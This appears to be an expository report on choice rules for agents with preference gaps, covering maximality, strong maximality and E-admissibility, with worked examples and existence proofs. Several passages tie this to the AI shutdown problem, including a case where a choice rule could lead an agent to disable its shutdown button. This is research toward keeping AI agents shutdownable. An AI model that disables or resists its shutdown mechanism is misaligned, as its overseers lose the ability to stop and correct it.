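# Maximality, optimality and other choice rules for agents with preference gaps

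## Preferences with gaps, and the example used throughout

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. The standard theory assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. In principle, the agent can then rank all its options on one scale and choose whatever comes top. But someone torn between a career in law and a career in music may prefer neither. If she valued them equally, a slightly better salary at the law firm would make her prefer law, yet it may leave her just as torn. Philosophers and economists call her preferences incomplete, and say there is a preference gap between two options when an agent neither prefers one nor values them equally.

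An agent with preference gaps still has to act, so it needs a rule for which options it may choose. Theorists have proposed many such rules, and they don't all permit the same options. These differences now matter to engineers too, because some researchers want to give artificial agents preference gaps so that the agents will let people switch them off.

### Preference, indifference and gap

An agent strictly prefers X to Y when it ranks X above Y. If it has no strict preference either way, it may be indifferent, meaning that any improvement or worsening of either option would give it a strict preference. For example, a traveller who is indifferent between two identical train seats will prefer one of them if it costs a pound less.

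A preference gap is a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is made better or worse in some way. Thornley (2025) illustrates this with ice cream in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No single utility function (an assignment of one number to each option, higher for better) can represent these preferences. Pistachio would need the same number as both plain mint and mint with chips, but mint with chips would need a higher number than plain mint.

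The ice cream case also serves as a test for preference gaps. Suppose an agent has no preference between two options, X and Y, and X is replaced with a slightly better version, X+. If the agent was indifferent between X and Y, it should prefer X+ to Y, because it prefers X+ to X and ranks X and Y equally. If it still has no preference, the usual conclusion is that it has a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens 2024) sets out this reasoning and traces the idea to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage. The test works just as well with a slightly worse version of X, in which case an indifferent agent should prefer Y.

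The inference requires a form of transitivity, namely that if the agent prefers something to one of two level options, it also prefers it to the other. Van Hees and colleagues prove that the test is valid exactly when the agent's ranking of the three options has this property. An agent without it could rank X+ above X, treat both as level with Y, and have no gaps. An observer who knows only that the agent prefers X+ to X and that it has no other preference among the three cannot tell whether the agent has a gap or lacks this property. This is a fair objection to using the test on people, whose preferences may well not be transitive. It does not apply to agents whose preferences come from a set of utility functions, as described below, because those preferences are always transitive.

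The size of the change also matters. Thornley would prefer pistachio to mint if the mint had raisins in it. A large enough change can close a gap, so a preference that appears only after a large change is not evidence of indifference. Thornley calls preferences locally incomplete when a large enough change would close the gap, and globally incomplete when no change would.

Whether people have gaps in their preferences depends partly on what counts as a preference. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count an attraction to one option as a preference only if it is stable over time and under irrelevant changes of presentation. By that standard, the evidence for gaps is good. In one experiment they describe, subjects compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. When asked to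 choose, 48% of 104 subjects chose the full clean-up. Another 170 subjects had to name a cost that would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% of them gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. Someone who defines preference by a single choice in a single setting could instead attribute the difference to a bias in one of the two methods.

Mistaking a preference gap for irrationality can do harm. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an AI assistant that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she must always pick one of two answers, even when she cannot compare them, she may pick differently on different days. They prove that she will then look less than fully rational to the assistant, which in their model can weaken its reason to defer to her.

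### A set of utility functions in place of one

Doubts about completeness are as old as the modern theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, thought it "very dubious" whether the idealisation was appropriate. Robert Aumann, who worked out the first systematic theory without it in 1962, found completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote both remarks and give the definition that has become the usual way to model gaps. It replaces the single utility function with a set U of them:

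X is at least as good as Y if and only if u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U.

The members of U are the agent's admissible utilities. The agent prefers X to Y when every admissible utility ranks X at least as high as Y and at least one ranks it higher. The agent is indifferent when all of them assign X and Y the same number, and has a gap when one ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher. The agent's preferences are transitive, because if every function ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function ranks X at least as high as Z.

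The definition also shows why small improvements fail to close gaps. Suppose one admissible utility function puts X above Y by 6 and another puts Y above X by 10. If Y improves by 1 on both, the margins become 5 and 11. The functions still rank X and Y differently, so the gap remains.

The set of utility functions can simply describe the agent's preferences, whatever their source, and the agent need not consult the functions when it chooses. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok study preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They prove that, under a mild technical condition on the outcomes, if an agent satisfies the standard axioms apart from completeness, some set of utility functions represents its preferences. The set is unique only in a qualified sense. For example, adding a weighted average of two functions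 already in the set changes no preference, because the average ranks two lotteries the same way whenever both functions agree on them. McCarthy and colleagues show that the result does not extend to every space of options. When the space has uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy the independence axiom and a standard continuity axiom, yet no set of utility functions represents them.

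The same mathematics can describe gaps in an agent's preferences and gaps in what someone else knows about them. Cailloux and Destercke discuss methods for both cases. In the second, an adviser with too little information about a client considers every ranking that fits what the client has revealed so far, and counts one option as "necessarily preferred" to another when all of those rankings agree. Asking the client more questions might fill these gaps, but it would not help with the agents discussed here, because their preferences are themselves incomplete.

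Preference gaps can come from a set of probabilities as well as from a set of utilities. An agent with one utility function but several probability distributions has a gap between two options when one has higher expected utility (the probability-weighted average of the utilities) under some distributions and the other has higher expected utility under others. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2018) interprets a set of probabilities as a lack of confidence about what is likely, and a set of utilities as a lack of confidence about one's own tastes.

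### The running example

Suppose an agent compares five job offers. The utility function u1 scores them by pay, and u2 scores them by free time. Offer A pays very well but leaves almost no free time, and B is the reverse. C is a modest compromise, and D is a slightly worse one. A-minus is the same job as A on slightly worse terms.

The admissible utilities are the weighted averages w × u1 + (1 − w) × u2, where w is any number from 0 to 1. They include u1 (when w is 1) and u2 (when w is 0).

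| Option | u1 | u2 | Value when u1 has weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A-minus | 9 | −1 | 10w − 1 |

The u1 and u2 columns are enough to determine the agent's preferences. If one option scores higher than another on both functions, it also scores higher on every average of them. If each option scores higher on one of the functions, the agent has a preference gap, because u1 and u2 are themselves admissible.

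The five options make ten pairs, and the agent has a preference in only two of them. It prefers A to A-minus, since A is ahead by exactly 1 whatever the weight, and it prefers C to D for the same reason. The other eight pairs are gaps.

| Pair | u1 favours | u2 favours | Weight on u1 at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 0.5 |
| A and C | A | C | 0.4 |
| A and D | A | D | 0.3 |
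| B and C | C | B | 0.6 |
| B and D | D | B | 0.7 |
| B and A-minus | A-minus | B | 0.55 |
| C and A-minus | A-minus | C | 0.5 |
| D and A-minus | A-minus | D | 0.4 |

This agent is not indifferent between any two of the five options, even where the last column shows a tie. At a weight of exactly 0.4, A and C have the same average value, but C's is higher at 0.39 and A's is higher at 0.41, and all three averages are admissible.

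The improvement test confirms the gaps using only the options already in the example. The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B. B plays the same role as pistachio in the ice cream example. Likewise, the agent prefers C to D, but has no preference between A and C or between A and D.

These gaps are local in Thornley's sense, and we can measure the improvement needed to close them. Adding the same amount k to both of B's scores gives k and 10 + k, against A's 10 and 0. The two functions still disagree for any k below 10. Above 10 they agree, and the agent prefers the improved B. A smaller improvement is enough for C, since any k above 6 puts it ahead of A on both functions.

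The preferences do not depend on the units of u1 and u2. Multiplying every u2 score by 100 leaves the agent with the same two preferences and eight gaps, because unanimity only requires comparing scores within each function. Rules that compare u1 scores with u2 scores, such as worst-case rules, require the two scales to be comparable.

### Greatest options and maximal options

A menu is the set of options available in one choice. A rule permits some of these options, and those form the choice set. When the choice set has several members, the agent may take any of them.

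An option is greatest in a menu if it is at least as good as every other option there. It is maximal, or undominated, if the agent prefers no other option in the menu to it. This report uses "greatest" rather than "optimal" because "optimal" has two meanings in this field. Van Hees and colleagues use it for the greatest option, but it can also mean an option that ranks highest under at least one admissible utility.

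Every greatest option is maximal. If preferences are complete, every maximal option is also greatest, since an option to which nothing is preferred must be at least as good as everything else. If preferences have gaps, a maximal option may not be greatest. When the menu contains only A and B, neither is at least as good as the other, so there is no greatest option. Both are maximal, though, because the agent prefers neither to the other. The full menu of five also has no greatest option, and its maximal options are A, B and C.

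A finite menu always has at least one maximal option. If we start at any option and keep moving to one the agent prefers, transitivity prevents us from returning to an option we have left. Since the menu is finite, we must eventually reach an option to which the agent prefers no other.

An agent with a policy of choosing only greatest options would therefore have an empty choice set on the menu of A and B, but it would still end up doing something. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that an agent may have to choose even if it hasn't finished judging.

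### Shutdown and trajectory-length

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for the problem's difficulty when catastrophe is at stake still needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. Thornley takes the difficulty seriously and proposes preference gaps as the remedy. A trajectory is roughly one possible life of the agent, and its trajectory-length is the number of timesteps the agent runs before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. Indifference about length would not be enough, because any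 small advantage to running longer would give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. POST puts a gap between every pair of different-length trajectories, so even a large advantage gives the agent no such reason. But a gap only removes a preference, so if an agent has no preference between leaving the button alone and spending resources to disable it, a permissive enough choice rule will let it do either.

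## Choosing any option that nothing beats

Maximality is the rule that permits every undominated option in a menu and rejects the rest. If S is the menu and ≻ stands for strict preference, we can write it like this:

Maximality permits x in S if and only if there is no y in S with y ≻ x.

Among the five job offers, maximality permits A, B and C, and rejects A-minus and D. One preferred alternative is enough to rule an option out, so maximality rejects D because C beats it, even though D has preference gaps with A and B. If the employer withdrew C, no remaining offer would beat D, and maximality would permit it.

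### Where the rule comes from

In Sen's terms, an optimiser chooses only a greatest option, while a maximiser accepts any maximal one. He illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot settle on one. If the donkey is indifferent between the haystacks, both are greatest options and an optimiser could choose either. But if it cannot rank them, neither is greatest and an optimiser has nothing to choose. A maximiser can still choose either haystack, since neither is worse than any other option, but not starvation, which is worse than both.

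Statisticians know the rule from Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probabilities, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) credits him with introducing it. Cailloux and Destercke trace it to Aumann's work of 1962. Some papers credit both Walley and Sen. *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld* (2021), for example, calls the rule "Walley–Sen maximality".

Walley's agent has preference gaps because it uses a set of probability distributions, and it prefers X to Y if X has the higher expected utility under all of them. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) gives an example in which the agent must take one of six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

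| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% heads | Expected value at 70% heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

A bet's expected value is linear in the chance of heads, so a bet that has a higher expected value than another in both of the last two columns also has a higher one everywhere in between. Bet 5 beats bet 4, and bet 1 beats bet 6. These are the only preferences, so maximality permits bets 1, 2, 3 and 5.

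### Better under every utility, or never worse and sometimes better

Authors differ on what it takes for one option to beat another. On the strict version, X beats Y only if every admissible utility ranks X higher. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) uses this version, with probabilities in place of utilities. This report uses the weak version, on which X beats Y if no admissible utility ranks X lower and at least one ranks it higher.

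Suppose the employer behind C makes a second offer, C-plus, with the same free time and slightly better pay. C-plus scores 5 on u1 and 4 on u2, while C scores 4 on both. When u1 has weight w, C-plus is worth 4 + w and C is worth 4, so C-plus is better at every weight except zero, where the two tie. On the weak version, C-plus beats C, so maximality rejects C. On the strict version, the tie prevents C-plus from beating C, so the agent may still choose C and forgo the extra pay.

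The two versions disagree only because the range includes a weight of zero. If the admissible utilities included every weight above zero but not zero itself, C-plus would beat C on both versions. The disagreement doesn't arise for the original five offers, because neither of the agent's two preferences involves a tie at any weight.

Walley's definition lies between the strict and weak versions. It counts X as better than Y if X has higher expected utility under every distribution, or if X pays at least as much as Y in every possible state of the world and more in some state. Suppose a bet on the same coin wins 18 on heads and loses 7 on tails. Its expected value is zero if the chance of heads is 28%, and positive if the chance is any higher. On the weak version, the agent prefers taking the bet to declining it. On Walley's definition, the agent has no preference, because the expected gain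 is not positive under every distribution and the bet loses money on tails. Troffaes instead removes the options that another option equals or beats in every state, then applies the strict version to the rest. He shows that this gives the same choice set as Walley's definition when the menu is compact, a condition explained below.

The weak version seems right for an agent that takes all its admissible utilities seriously, since such an agent has a reason to take the pay rise and no reason to refuse it. But the strict version has mathematical advantages that matter for infinite menus.

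### Strong maximality

Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that maximality gives too little weight to indifference. He thinks that if an agent is indifferent between two options, a rule should permit both or neither whenever both are available. Maximality can break this requirement if preferences are not transitive, which he illustrates with a teacher who has a range of possible marks for each of three students.

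| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and level with him in English. She counts Bob and Carol as equal, because each is clearly better than the other at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. If all three are up for a prize, maximality permits choosing Ann or Carol, since the teacher ranks nobody above either of them. It rules out Bob because she ranks Ann above him, even though she counts him as Carol's equal.

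Under Bradley's alternative, strong maximality, the agent first rejects every option that another option beats. It then rejects any option equal to a rejected one, and repeats this step until no more can be rejected. In the example, the agent rejects Bob because Ann beats him, then Carol because she is equal to Bob, which leaves only Ann.

This procedure can eliminate everything. Suppose the teacher decides that Ann and Carol are equal but keeps her other rankings. The procedure then eliminates Bob because Ann beats him, Carol because she equals Bob, and Ann because she equals Carol. To prevent this, the teacher's ranking needs a property called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which means that it contains no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, in which the last is better than the first. Her revised ranking contains such a chain, since Bob is at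 least as good as Carol, Carol is at least as good as Ann, and Ann is better than Bob.

Bradley proves that, when there are finitely many options, strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. If there is an offending chain, strong maximality eliminates every option on the menu made up of its members. The first member is eliminated because the last beats it. Each later member is either worse than the one before it or equal to it, so it is eliminated too. For the other direction, we group options linked by indifference. If every group is eliminated, each is beaten by some group. Because the menu is finite, following these defeats eventually leads back to a group already visited, and the route back is an offending chain.

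Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity but still a substantial requirement. Nishimura and Ok (2018) note in *Preference Structures* that it holds exactly when some complete and transitive ranking preserves all of the agent's preferences and indifferences.

Bradley anticipates the complaint that strong maximality indirectly reintroduces transitive indifference, and replies that an agent can carry out the elimination without assuming that indifference is transitive. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the rule treats Carol as if the teacher had ranked Ann above her, which the teacher has declined to do. The example also depends on counting Bob and Carol as equal. If maths and English were two admissible utilities that ranked Bob and Carol in opposite orders, there would be a preference gap between them, and rejecting Bob would not count against Carol.

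The dispute doesn't affect agents whose preferences come from a set of utility functions. Their preferences are transitive, so anything that beats an option also beats its equals. Bradley proves that maximality and strong maximality then permit the same options.

### Whether the rule permits too much

Nakharutai and colleagues point out that the set of options maximality permits can be any non-empty part of the menu, from a single option to all of them, which is not much help to someone with hundreds of options or little time to examine them. In their example, maximality permits four of the five options.

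They propose rules that return at most k options, a limit the user sets in advance. One of these rules minimizes the regret from leaving options out, where regret means the largest expected loss from not having switched to another option. In the example, this rule returns only the fourth option if k is 1, and only the first and second if k is 2. The option returned is always undominated when k is 1, but for larger k the rule guarantees only that at least one option on the list is undominated, so the list may also include options that another option beats.

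Bradley also calls maximality "too permissive", but a distinction he draws can help defend it. He separates the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. If an agent takes job B from the full menu, its preferences explain why it didn't take D, but not why it took B over A. Bradley says that explanation must draw on something else, such as how the options were presented or a social convention. A rule that allowed B and rejected A would add a ranking that the agent doesn't have.

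The choice set also shrinks as preferences become more definite. If Troffaes's agent knew nothing about the coin, none of the six bets would beat another, and maximality would permit all of them. The agent knows that the chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, so maximality permits four. If the agent knew that the coin was fair, maximality would permit only bet 3.

Nishimura and Ok combine both ideas in one model. Their agent has two relations, one for the rankings it is sure of, which may have gaps, and one for what it does when it has to choose between two options. It chooses only from the options that are undominated under the first relation, as maximality requires, and uses the second to narrow them down. Thornley's condition called Maximality instead requires the agent to choose at random among the permitted options.

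This defence works against the general complaint that the rule leaves too many options. The philosopher Isaac Levi, however, would reject C because no admissible utility ranks it top. The defence works less well here because Levi's objection appeals to the same utilities that define the agent's preferences. Axioms offer another way to compare the two rules, and *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives conditions that characterise each.

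### When an undominated option exists

An agent that has to act needs a rule that always permits at least one option. Choosing an undominated option meets this need on every finite menu if the agent's preferences are acyclic, meaning that no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. Moving repeatedly from an option to one that beats it then never returns to an earlier option, so it must end at an undominated one. Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than transitivity, but it is necessary for the rule to work on every finite menu, because a menu made up of the members of a cycle has no undominated option.

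Many menus are infinite. A shopper with £100 can divide it between bread and wine in endless ways, and an agent may be able to set a dial to any position. The usual result for these cases is the Bergstrom–Walker theorem, named after the economists Theodore Bergstrom and Mark Walker, who published their versions in 1975 and 1977. It says that a menu has an undominated option if three conditions hold:

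- The menu is compact. This means that whenever a collection of open sets covers the menu, finitely many of those sets are enough to cover it. For points on a line or in a plane, it is the same as being closed (containing its own boundary) and bounded.
- The agent's preferences are acyclic.
- For each option x, the set of options that x beats is open. In other words, if x beats y, it also beats every option close enough to y.

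Zuanon (2009), in *A Note on Maximal Elements for Acyclic Binary Relations*, states the theorem in this form and proves a more general one. The original has a short proof, which reduces the infinite case to the finite one:

1. Suppose the menu has no undominated option. Then for every option y, some option x beats y.
2. Write L(x) for the set of options that x beats. By step 1, every option is in at least one of these sets, so together they cover the menu.
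3. Each L(x) is open and the menu is compact, so a finite number of them, L(x1) to L(xn), cover the menu.
4. The options x1 to xn are themselves in the menu. Each of them is therefore in one of these sets, which means that another option on the list beats it.
5. The finite menu of x1 to xn now has no undominated option. This contradicts the result for finite menus, because the preferences are acyclic.

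None of the three conditions can be dropped. Without compactness, for example, the menu could contain every salary from 0 up to but not including 10. If an agent prefers more money, its preferences have no cycles, and the set of salaries below any given one is open. But there is always a higher salary, so every salary on the menu is dominated.

To see why acyclicity is needed, consider a menu of rock, paper and scissors, and an agent that prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. The menu is compact because it is finite, and every set of options is open because the options are isolated, but each option loses to another.

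Openness can fail even when the menu is compact and preferences are transitive. Suppose a seller can choose any time from 11 o'clock to noon to accept an offer. The price rises steadily, but the offer lapses at exactly noon. The menu includes both end points, so it is compact, and the seller's preferences are transitive. Accepting at 11:30 beats waiting until noon, but it doesn't beat accepting just before noon, so the set of times that 11:30 beats is not open. At any time before noon, the seller can do better by waiting a little longer, and noon is the worst option, so every option is beaten by another.

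Compactness can be weakened, because only the better end of a menu matters. If the salaries include every amount above 0 up to and including 10, the menu is not compact, but 10 is undominated. Zuanon shows that it is enough for every cover by open, downward-closed sets to have a finite subcover. A set is downward-closed if it contains everything below each of its options. The salary menu meets this condition, because any such cover includes a set that contains 10 and therefore every other salary. Duggan shows in *General conditions for existence of maximal elements via the uncovered set* that, even if preferences are unrestricted, the standard topological conditions guarantee an option whose set of preferred alternatives is minimal, meaning that it does not strictly contain any other option's set. In rock, paper, scissors all three options qualify, since exactly one option beats each.

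### A second route, through Zorn's lemma

The weak version of dominance can fail the openness condition. C-plus, with scores of 5 and 4, beats C, with scores of 4 and 4. An offer with scores of 4 and 4.001 is almost identical to C, but C-plus doesn't beat it, because the offer has slightly more free time. On the strict version, C-plus doesn't beat C, so the problem doesn't arise.

This is an instance of a general conflict that David Schmeidler proved in 1971, in a theorem Nishimura and Ok cite. Suppose an agent's options form a space with no breaks, such as a line or a plane, and its preferences are transitive and rank at least one option strictly above another. If the agent has preference gaps, then either its "at least as good" relation doesn't include all its own limits or its strict preference isn't open.

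An older theorem doesn't need openness. *Existence of maximals via right traces* (Quartieri 2021) traces it to a 1945 article on fixed points by Alexander Doniphan Wallace. The theorem requires a compact menu and a transitive "at least as good" relation, and for each option x, the set of options at least as good as x must be closed. Preferences that come from a set of continuous utility functions always meet the last condition, because if each of a series of options scores at least as high as x on every function, so does the option they approach.

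Troffaes proves a version of this theorem with Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for showing that infinite sets have maximal members. A chain is a set of options in which any two are comparable, meaning that one is at least as good as the other. By the lemma, the menu has a maximal option if every chain in it has an upper bound, which is an option in the menu at least as good as everything in the chain.

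To find the upper bound, we take, for each member of the chain, the set of options at least as good as it. Any finite number of these sets have an option in common, namely the best of the corresponding members. Since the sets are closed and the menu is compact, some option belongs to all of them, and that option is an upper bound for the chain. The proof shows that a maximal option exists but not how to find one.

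Wallace's theorem assumes transitivity, while the Bergstrom–Walker theorem assumes only acyclicity. Quartieri compares options by which options rank above them. He derives both theorems from one condition on this comparison and shows that a weaker form of the condition is necessary and sufficient for every compact menu to contain an undominated option.

Quartieri (2022) credits the economist José Alcantud with showing that, for a single menu, the Bergstrom–Walker conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Whenever an acyclic preference has an undominated option, some way of defining the open sets satisfies them. To see why, let m be an undominated option, and count as open the whole menu and every set that leaves m out. Nothing beats m, so no L(x) contains it, and every L(x) is therefore open. The menu is compact because the only open set containing m is the whole menu, so every open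 cover must include it. But you have to know that m is undominated before you can define the open sets this way, so the result is little practical help in finding an undominated option.

### Ever cheaper ways to do the same thing

Maximality can give odd results even when an undominated option exists. Suppose a landowner can drain a marsh at any cost above zero and up to 1, with the same result whatever the cost, or leave it alone and spend nothing. She has one utility function for farming and another for wildlife. Draining the marsh at cost c scores 10 − c for farming and −c for wildlife, while leaving it alone scores 0 for farming and 10 for wildlife. She prefers cheaper drainage to more expensive drainage, and has a preference gap between draining the marsh at any available cost and leaving it alone.

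Every option to drain the marsh is beaten by another, because she could always drain it for half the price. Nothing beats leaving the marsh alone, so maximality requires her to do that, even though there is no price on the menu at which she prefers it to draining.

This is consistent with the Bergstrom–Walker theorem. The menu consists of all amounts from 0 to 1, which is compact. Draining at a given cost beats draining at every higher cost, and those costs form an open set. Leaving the marsh doesn't beat any option, and the empty set counts as open. All three conditions hold, and there is an undominated option, as the theorem implies.

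For maximality to give sensible results, we also want every beaten option to be beaten by an undominated one. Troffaes proves that this holds under the closedness condition of Wallace's theorem. For any option x, the options in the menu that are at least as good as x form a smaller compact menu, which has an undominated option w. Anything in the full menu that beat w would, by transitivity, be at least as good as x, and so would be in the smaller menu. Nothing in the full menu therefore beats w. If some option y beats x, the same argument starting from y gives an undominated option that is at least as good as y and so beats x.

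The marsh example fails the closedness condition. The options at least as good as draining the marsh for 0.5 are those that drain it for 0.5 or less. Their limit as the cost approaches zero is spending nothing, which leaves the marsh wet and so is not in the set.

The same thing could happen in a model of shutdown. Suppose an agent has a preference gap between disabling its shutdown button and leaving it alone, and can disable it using any amount of resources above zero. Maximality would then require the agent to leave the button alone. If there were instead one way to disable the button and an endless series of ways to keep it working, each using fewer resources than the last, maximality would require the agent to disable it, even though neither requirement reflects a preference about the button.

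A rule that rejects an option only if an undominated option beats it would not help much. It would let the landowner drain the marsh, but it would also let her pay the full price when cheaper ways were available. It is better to change the menu. If costs come in whole pennies, draining the marsh for a penny and leaving it alone are both undominated, so maximality permits both. An actual machine has only finitely many actions, so one of them is always the cheapest way to do a given thing.

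## Choosing an option that is best under some utility function

Maximality lets the agent take job C, yet C is not the best offer under any weighting of pay and free time. A stricter rule permits an option only if at least one admissible utility ranks it top, alone or in a tie. If S is the menu and U is the set of admissible utilities, we can write it like this:

Optimality under some utility permits choosing x from S if and only if some u in U has u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in S.

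This rule permits choosing x only if a single utility function ranks x at least as high as every rival. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, some function ranks x at least as high as that rival, and the function can differ from one rival to another.

Isaac Levi introduced the rule in 1974 as E-admissibility, where E stands for expectation. In his original version, the agent has one utility function and a set of permissible probability distributions, and an option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of them. Levi elaborated the rule in 1980 and 1986. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, he uses it to argue that comparing options two at a time is not always enough to evaluate a choice.

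*Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (Levi 1999) also covers agents with several utility functions. The agent may pair any permissible probability distribution with any permissible utility function, and an option qualifies if it is best under at least one such pair. If only one distribution is permissible, this is the rule stated above. E-admissibility is a convenient name for both versions.

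### The rule applied to the job offers

| Weight on u1 | A | B | C | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | B |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | B |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | A |

The values of A and B always add up to 10, so the better of the two is worth at least 5. C is worth 4 at every weight, so it is never best. But neither A nor B dominates it, because C is worth more than A at weights below 0.4 and more than B at weights above 0.6. E-admissibility therefore permits only A and B, while maximality also permits C.

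*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, uses the same numbers divided by ten. Its options are bets, and instead of a weight it uses the chance of an event, which can be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

Troffaes notes in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that E-admissibility and maximality coincide on every menu of two options, so they can disagree only on larger menus. C is E-admissible when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. E-admissibility therefore violates a condition on expanding menus that maximality satisfies.

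### Best options are undominated, apart from ties

If dominance is strict, an option x that is best under some admissible utility function u is undominated. Another option y strictly dominates x only if every admissible utility function ranks y above x, and u ranks nothing above x.

On the weak version, y can beat x even when u assigns them the same utility. If the only offers are C and C-plus, which is C with slightly better pay, both are best under a utility function that gives pay no weight. C is therefore E-admissible even though C-plus beats it.

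In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, Seamus Bradley (not the Bradley who proposed strong maximality) gives a similar example. One bet pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads, and another pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. The bets tie if the coin always lands heads or never does, so the ten-toss bet is E-admissible, although it is worse in every other case. Bradley rules it out by keeping only those E-admissible options that are also undominated.

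This problem can't arise if x is top at a weight strictly between 0 and 1. If y scored at least as high as x on both u1 and u2, and higher on one of them, y would have a higher average at that weight, so x would not be top. *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information* (Utkin and Augustin, 2005) makes the corresponding point about distributions that give every state a positive probability.

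With that qualification, every E-admissible option is undominated. C shows that the converse is false.

### Levi's argument against maximalists

Levi uses "maximalists" for those who would let an agent choose any undominated option, among them Sen, Walley and the philosopher Hans Herzberger. Applied to the job offers, his argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that cannot settle on one way of evaluating its options should treat every evaluation it has not ruled out as permissible, and no others.
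2. An agent should choose an option only if the option is best under at least one permissible evaluation.
3. C is not best under any permissible evaluation.
4. Therefore, the agent should not choose C.

Maximalists deny step 2. Levi supports it by analogy with belief, arguing that just as we shouldn't judge a proposition true if we have ruled out that it is true, we shouldn't judge an option admissible if we have ruled out every evaluation that would make it best. The analogy is not very strong, because believing something means taking it to be true, but an agent can choose an option without taking it to be best. Levi himself says that choosing an E-admissible option doesn't commit the agent to judging it optimal under all the permissible distributions, or under a uniquely correct one.

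His better argument compares two versions of a choice in which the agent can take either of two gambles or decline both. The payoffs depend on whether hypothesis H1 or H2 is true, and the agent treats every probability for H1 from 0 to 1 as permissible.

| Option | Version 1: if H1 | Version 1: if H2 | Version 2: if H1 | Version 2: if H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $55 | −$45 | $45 | −$55 |
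| Second gamble | −$45 | $55 | −$55 | $45 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In both versions, the agent has a preference gap between every pair of options, so maximality permits all three. But in version 1, the expected values of the gambles always add up to $10, so one of them is always worth at least $5 and declining is never best. In version 2, they add up to −$10, and declining is best whenever the probability of H1 is between 45% and 55%. E-admissibility therefore permits declining only in version 2. Levi objects that maximality treats the two cases alike because it uses only pairwise comparisons.

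In his 1980 book, Levi made an exception to this view by allowing maximality in certain special cases, but he withdrew the exception after criticism from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* shows how much an agent's choices can reveal about the weights it admits. Suppose an observer knows how every job scores on u1 and u2 and wants to know whether the agent admits a weight of 0.5. The observer offers A, B and a compromise that scores 5 on both functions. At a weight of 0.5 all three tie, and at any other weight either A or B is worth more than 5. An agent that follows E-admissibility will therefore permit the compromise if and only if it admits a weight of 0.5.

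Seidenfeld and his co-authors construct a menu of this kind for every probability distribution over a finite number of states. If two agents have the same utility function but different sets of distributions, E-admissibility always gives them different choice sets on at least one menu.

The choices of an agent that follows maximality reveal less about which utility functions it admits. Suppose one agent admits only u1 and u2, and another also admits all their weighted averages. Adding the averages changes no preference, so maximality permits both agents to choose the same options from every menu.

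Some of the loss remains even when both sets already include all their averages. Schervish and colleagues describe two such sets that differ by a single distribution, which gives three states probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. They consider three bets:

- One pays 0.2 in every state.
- One pays 1 in the first state and nothing otherwise.
- One pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states.

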